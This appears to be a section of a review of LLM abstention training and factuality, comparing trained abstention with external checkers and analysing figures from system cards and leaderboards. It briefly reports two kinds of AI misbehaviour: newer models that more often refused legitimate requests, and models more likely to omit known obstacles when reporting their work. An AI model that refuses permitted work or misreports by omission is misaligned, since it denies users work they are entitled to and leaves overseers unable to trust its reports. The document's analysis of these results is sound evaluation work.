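A model trained to abstain can lower its selective risk by choosing better which answers to withhold or by getting more answers right. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, separated the two effects. (This is a different team from those behind R-Tuning and CalibraRL.) At coverage c,

selective risk = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

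where r₀ is the share of questions that the starting model gets wrong. G_ans is the net number of its errors that training corrected, as a share of the questions still answered. G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the starting model would have got wrong.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got about 40 of every 100 TriviaQA questions wrong. After training with TruthRL's reward, it answered 73 and withheld answers to 27, about 24 of which it had originally got wrong. The researchers then withheld 27 of the original model's answers using semantic entropy, a checker that samples ten more answers and measures how much their meanings vary. About 24 of those withheld answers were also wrong. But training had also corrected four or five other errors, so the trained model gave 12 wrong answers, compared with 16 for the original model with the checker.

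The pattern was the same on average over three models and three datasets. The starting model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined to answer, compared with 84.6% of those withheld using semantic entropy. Weaker checkers did clearly worse, at 74.8% when the model judged its own answers and 59.5% when the checker used only the probability of the answer's tokens. TruthRL's abstentions therefore look impressive only when compared with a weak checker. The analysis is limited because it judges TruthRL's abstentions by the starting model's answers, since nobody knows what the trained model would have said.

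If the advantage comes from better answers, ordinary accuracy training plus a checker should work as well. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training each model with a two-way reward and then adding a checker, either semantic entropy or a probe on the model's hidden state at the end of its response. The table shows average selective risk, with the checker's threshold set to match the coverage of each abstention-trained model. UCPO, a method similar to TruthRL, adjusts the value of abstaining during training.

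| Abstention training | Its own selective risk | Untrained model: semantic entropy / probe | Accuracy-trained model: semantic entropy / probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% / 24.8% | 22.8% / 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% / 31.5% | 27.4% / 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% / 26.1% | 25.5% / 22.6% |

By this measure, R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a checker on the untrained model. TruthRL beat that baseline by more than 4 points, but accuracy training closed the gap.

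Whether combining accuracy training with a probe beats TruthRL depends on the model. Over three settings of TruthRL's abstention reward, the combination had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. It had lower risk in all nine comparisons on Qwen3-8B, but in only 8 of 18 on the other two models, where its average risk was 0.3 points higher. Even equal risk would count against abstention training, because the developer can still change the probe's threshold.

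Each model and its probe were trained and tested on questions from the same dataset, which made the probe's test easier. Terven and colleagues' checker worked less well when the dataset changed. The probe also has to be refitted whenever the model changes. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy training often weakened the confidence signals that need no graded answers, including semantic entropy, while the refitted probe was much more stable.

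Fine-tuning and a separate checker can also work together. When Zhang and colleagues added a probe to TruthRL's version of Qwen3-8B, the combination sometimes beat, at low coverage, the accuracy-trained model with a probe. But a checker can only make such a model more cautious, because it has no answer to show when the model abstains.

### Changing how cautious the system is

With a checker, a developer can change the threshold without retraining. On 200 TriviaQA questions, raising the threshold from 60% to 95% cut the coverage of Terven and colleagues' learned checker from 45.7% to 1.3%. For the best reinforcement-learning version, which had to follow the threshold in its prompt, coverage fell only from 29.8% to 24.5%.

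Retraining with a different reward doesn't always help either. In eight of Zhang and colleagues' nine combinations of model and dataset, TruthRL's coverage varied by less than 5 points across abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. In Wei and colleagues' experiment with retrieved pages, the same range of rewards moved abstention from 15% to 34%, so the effect depends on the setting.

Moon tried to teach OLMo 3 7B to follow a confidence threshold given in the prompt. The SFT examples used thresholds of 50% and 90%, and they showed the model answering only when a calibrated estimate of its chance of being right exceeded the threshold. The trained model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, a looser threshold that wasn't in the training examples. At 75% it answered 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised that to over 90%.

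Training on four thresholds made the model's decisions much more consistent. It answered 64% of questions at the 30% threshold, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. The added sentence still undid the abstention. Results were better on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where training on two thresholds raised the score from −0.054 to 0.088 at the 75% threshold, which the model hadn't been trained on. Always abstaining would score 0. Moon ran that experiment only once.

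Applying the threshold outside the model worked more reliably if the calibration data suited the questions. For the 12 models in the prompting experiment, a filter like Terven and colleagues' showed 46% of answers at a threshold of 50%, and 71% of those were right. At 75% it showed 17% of answers, of which 82% were right, and at 90% it showed 4%, of which 89% were right. But when Moon calibrated the filter on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, whose questions are often about obscure subjects, its score at the 75% threshold was lower than the score for always abstaining.

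A developer therefore needs graded answers to the kind of questions users will ask, though perhaps not many. For OLMo 3 at a threshold of 75%, a filter scored worse than always abstaining when calibrated on 100 graded answers, but better when calibrated on 200. Training may still be better when errors are heavily penalized. Moon cites experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) in which models trained for a single penalty beat an external threshold at high penalties, although each penalty required its own model.

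## What do developers report about the models people use?

Most of the controlled experiments so far used open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The developers of larger commercial models publish test results in system cards or model cards, reports that accompany a release. These results describe finished products and usually compare a new model with the one it replaces.

### From o4-mini to GPT-5

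In September 2025, OpenAI compared two of its small reasoning models, o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists gpt-5-thinking-mini as the successor to o4-mini. The older model answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer model answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%.

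The newer model gave 2 points fewer right answers and 49 points fewer wrong ones than o4-mini, or about 0.04 right answers lost for each wrong answer avoided. Because OpenAI rounds its percentages, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.06. This is about as low as the best result for TruthRL's three-way reward. Randomly withholding o4-mini's answers until it abstained as often as the newer model would have left about 12% right and 36% wrong. Random withholding would therefore have achieved 39 of the 49-point reduction in wrong answers, but the newer model gave nearly twice as many right answers as that would have left. Still, about 54% of the answers it gave were wrong, and its right-minus-wrong score was −4, slightly worse than always abstaining.

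The ratio of 0.04 right answers lost for each wrong answer avoided may be too low, because it comes from comparing two different models. If gpt-5-thinking-mini would have got 30% right by answering every question, then abstaining lost it 8 points of right answers and avoided 44 points of wrong ones, a ratio of 0.18. OpenAI's comparison doesn't include the forced-answer score needed to calculate the actual ratio.

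Wizwand's third-party leaderboard, *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, also lists scores for the larger models, and its scores for the two small models match OpenAI's. The table pairs each older model with its successor. The last two columns are computed.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
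| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 46% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 54% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 51% |

The larger models changed much less. Even gpt-5-thinking abstained on only 5% of questions, although it got 40% wrong. Abstaining makes less sense when an answer is more likely to be right than wrong, which may explain part of the difference. But o4-mini got about as few questions right as its successor and almost never abstained, so low accuracy alone doesn't lead a model to abstain.

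Reasoning doesn't explain the difference either. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that two early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, declined more questions than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. OpenAI suggested that reasoning might help a model identify questions it can't answer. But o4-mini also reasons before it answers, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training reduced abstention in open models.

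### Errors in ordinary conversations

SimpleQA consists of hard questions, and these models had to answer them without searching the web. OpenAI also measured errors on prompts from ChatGPT users, with browsing on. The first three columns of figures come from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The last column is an estimate based on the first and third.

| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major wrong claim | Correct claims per response | Wrong claims per response |
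|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |

Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking made about 0.8 fewer wrong claims per response and 0.5 fewer correct ones, so it lost roughly 0.6 correct claims for each wrong one removed. Compared with GPT-4o, gpt-5-main lost about 2.4 correct claims for each wrong one removed. Cutting claims at random would have lost nearly seven, so both newer models cut wrong claims disproportionately. Some of the lost correct claims may be details that users didn't need.

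The improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking is much larger here than on SimpleQA, where selective risk fell only from 46% to 42%. The newer model may be better at searching or at using what it finds, which would lower its error rate even if it were no better at recognising the limits of its own memory.

Later figures are hard to compare with these. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%, new data shows* gives OpenAI's rates of wrong claims as 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The shares of responses with a major error were 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8%, respectively, so GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5 on both measures. For GPT-5 Thinking, the rate of wrong claims is a quarter of the one in the table, but the share of responses with a major error is higher than in the table. OpenAI must have changed the prompts, the grading or the settings between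 the two tests, so readers can compare models only within a single system card.

Sometimes OpenAI publicises only the relative improvement. According to Peters (*OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*), the company reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer invented claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about medicine, law and finance. That could mean a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to just under 1%. The company also reported 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that had been flagged for factual errors. If the flagged errors came from the older model, this comparison favours the newer one, because the test consists of cases the older model had already got wrong, and even the older model might do better on a second attempt.

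### When an update makes errors more common

OpenAI's models made more factual errors after two updates that had aims other than factual accuracy. One was the October 2025 version of GPT-5, which was meant to handle sensitive conversations better. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that SimpleQA accuracy fell from 46% in the August version to 44% in the October one, while wrong answers rose from 49% to 52%. These changes are small and may partly be noise.

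A year later, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the 29 October version had higher factual error rates than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though lower rates than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model from August. OpenAI showed these rates only in a chart. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, average answer length fell by about 12%, and the length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. On the harder HealthBench questions, the score fell from 27.2 to 22.8.

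This resembles the losses that open models show after unrelated fine-tuning, but the cause is less certain because OpenAI compares two finished versions. A change in style can affect both which claims a model makes and how cautious it is.

The newest releases also show mixed results. According to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, the version of GPT-6.2 that reached ChatGPT on 23 November 2026 makes things up considerably less, but it unnecessarily refused legitimate requests slightly more often in OpenAI's tests with difficult prompts. Those refusals seem to concern safety rather than missing knowledge, so they don't measure over-abstention. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the Astra and Sol versions for professional users and developers. Both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work", according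 to a quotation from the card in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A test of factual questions would miss this, because a report can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true.

### Google's figures

Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro was more factual than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% to 72.1%. On two parts of the company's own FACTS benchmark, the error rate fell by 55% for questions that allow web search and by 35% for questions answered from memory.

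Better knowledge alone could explain the second figure. If both models had answered every question on SimpleQA Verified, the share of wrong answers would have fallen from 45.5% to 27.9%, a relative drop of 39%. Gemini 3 Pro's 88% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience suggests that it did rarely abstain.

Google DeepMind's disclosures vary by model. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes model cards as a source of essential information, including known limitations and ways of reducing them. But Werth reports in *Google refuses to disclose Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucination rates, raising transparency concerns* that Google declined to disclose how often Gemini 3.5 Flash invents facts, and contrasts this with the safety metrics that Anthropic and OpenAI publish. In late November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* listed a card for Gemini 4 Argon but none for Gemini 4 Carbon, the model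 with the highest net score on AA-Omniscience.

### Independent scores

AA-Omniscience tests every developer's models on the same questions. In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on version 1.1 with a net score of 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The net score can be combined with accuracy or the hallucination rate (which excludes right answers) to estimate how often two of these models were right and wrong.

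| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% |

Fable has the highest accuracy on the test, but Carbon gives far fewer wrong answers. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable would overtake Carbon if a wrong answer did only about half as much harm as a right answer did good. With a penalty of three points per error, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2.

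Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Since its net score is outside the top three, it answered at most about 49% of the questions correctly and must have abstained on roughly half. In June 2026, on the older version of the test, the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' table was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B. That model is far too small to answer most of the questions correctly, so it must have abstained on nearly all the ones it couldn't answer.

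The companies' positions have changed a lot in a year. When the test came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate, while OpenAI and xAI relied more on high accuracy. A Claude model now has the highest accuracy but a high implied hallucination rate, and Google's models have the two lowest rates. A developer's reputation for caution may therefore not apply to its next model.

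Models' knowledge has improved as well as their caution. In April 2026, the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis' table was 57%, for GPT-5.5. The November leader scored 68%, even though version 1.1 had dropped the questions that most models could already answer. Training on the published questions doesn't seem to explain much of the scores. Across 86 models, results on public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.991) and differed by an average of 0.2 points.

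Developers also have a new commercial reason to reward abstention. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains that version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis' main ranking gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucinations. If both enter as simple percentages, guessing would raise the total of a model with Carbon's results only when its chance of being right was above about 58%. That threshold is higher than the 50% implied by the test's own net score. OpenAI criticised ordinary benchmarks for creating the opposite incentive, which is to guess when unsure.

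### What the developers disclose about training

Public descriptions of training are much less detailed than the test results. According to Geekweek, OpenAI trains its reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which helps them try different approaches and notice their own mistakes. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says the company trained these two models with "similar methods" to GPT-6 Astra, and lists factuality among the resulting advances. Neither description specifies how heavily training penalizes a wrong answer relative to an abstention. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranks admitting uncertainty above giving confident information that may be wrong, but this is a goal rather than a training method. Google's and Anthropic's results in the comparisons above also come without a reward or a set of abstention examples that another team could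 reproduce.

Without those details, readers can't attribute a difference between two releases to truthfulness training. The newer model may be larger or trained on more recent data, and so answer more questions correctly. It may also reason longer, search better or have a different default style, and several of these usually change at once. Even in the o4-mini comparison, where accuracy hardly changed, readers can't tell whether the extra abstention came from a penalty for errors, examples of abstention or some other part of the training.

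To isolate the effect, a developer would have to train the same starting model twice with the same data and tools, changing only how the training treats wrong answers and abstentions. Wei and colleagues did this with Llama when they compared two-way and three-way rewards. No developer appears to have published such a comparison for a production model. Among released model families, the published stages of Tülu 3 come closest, but they differ in much more than the treatment of abstention.
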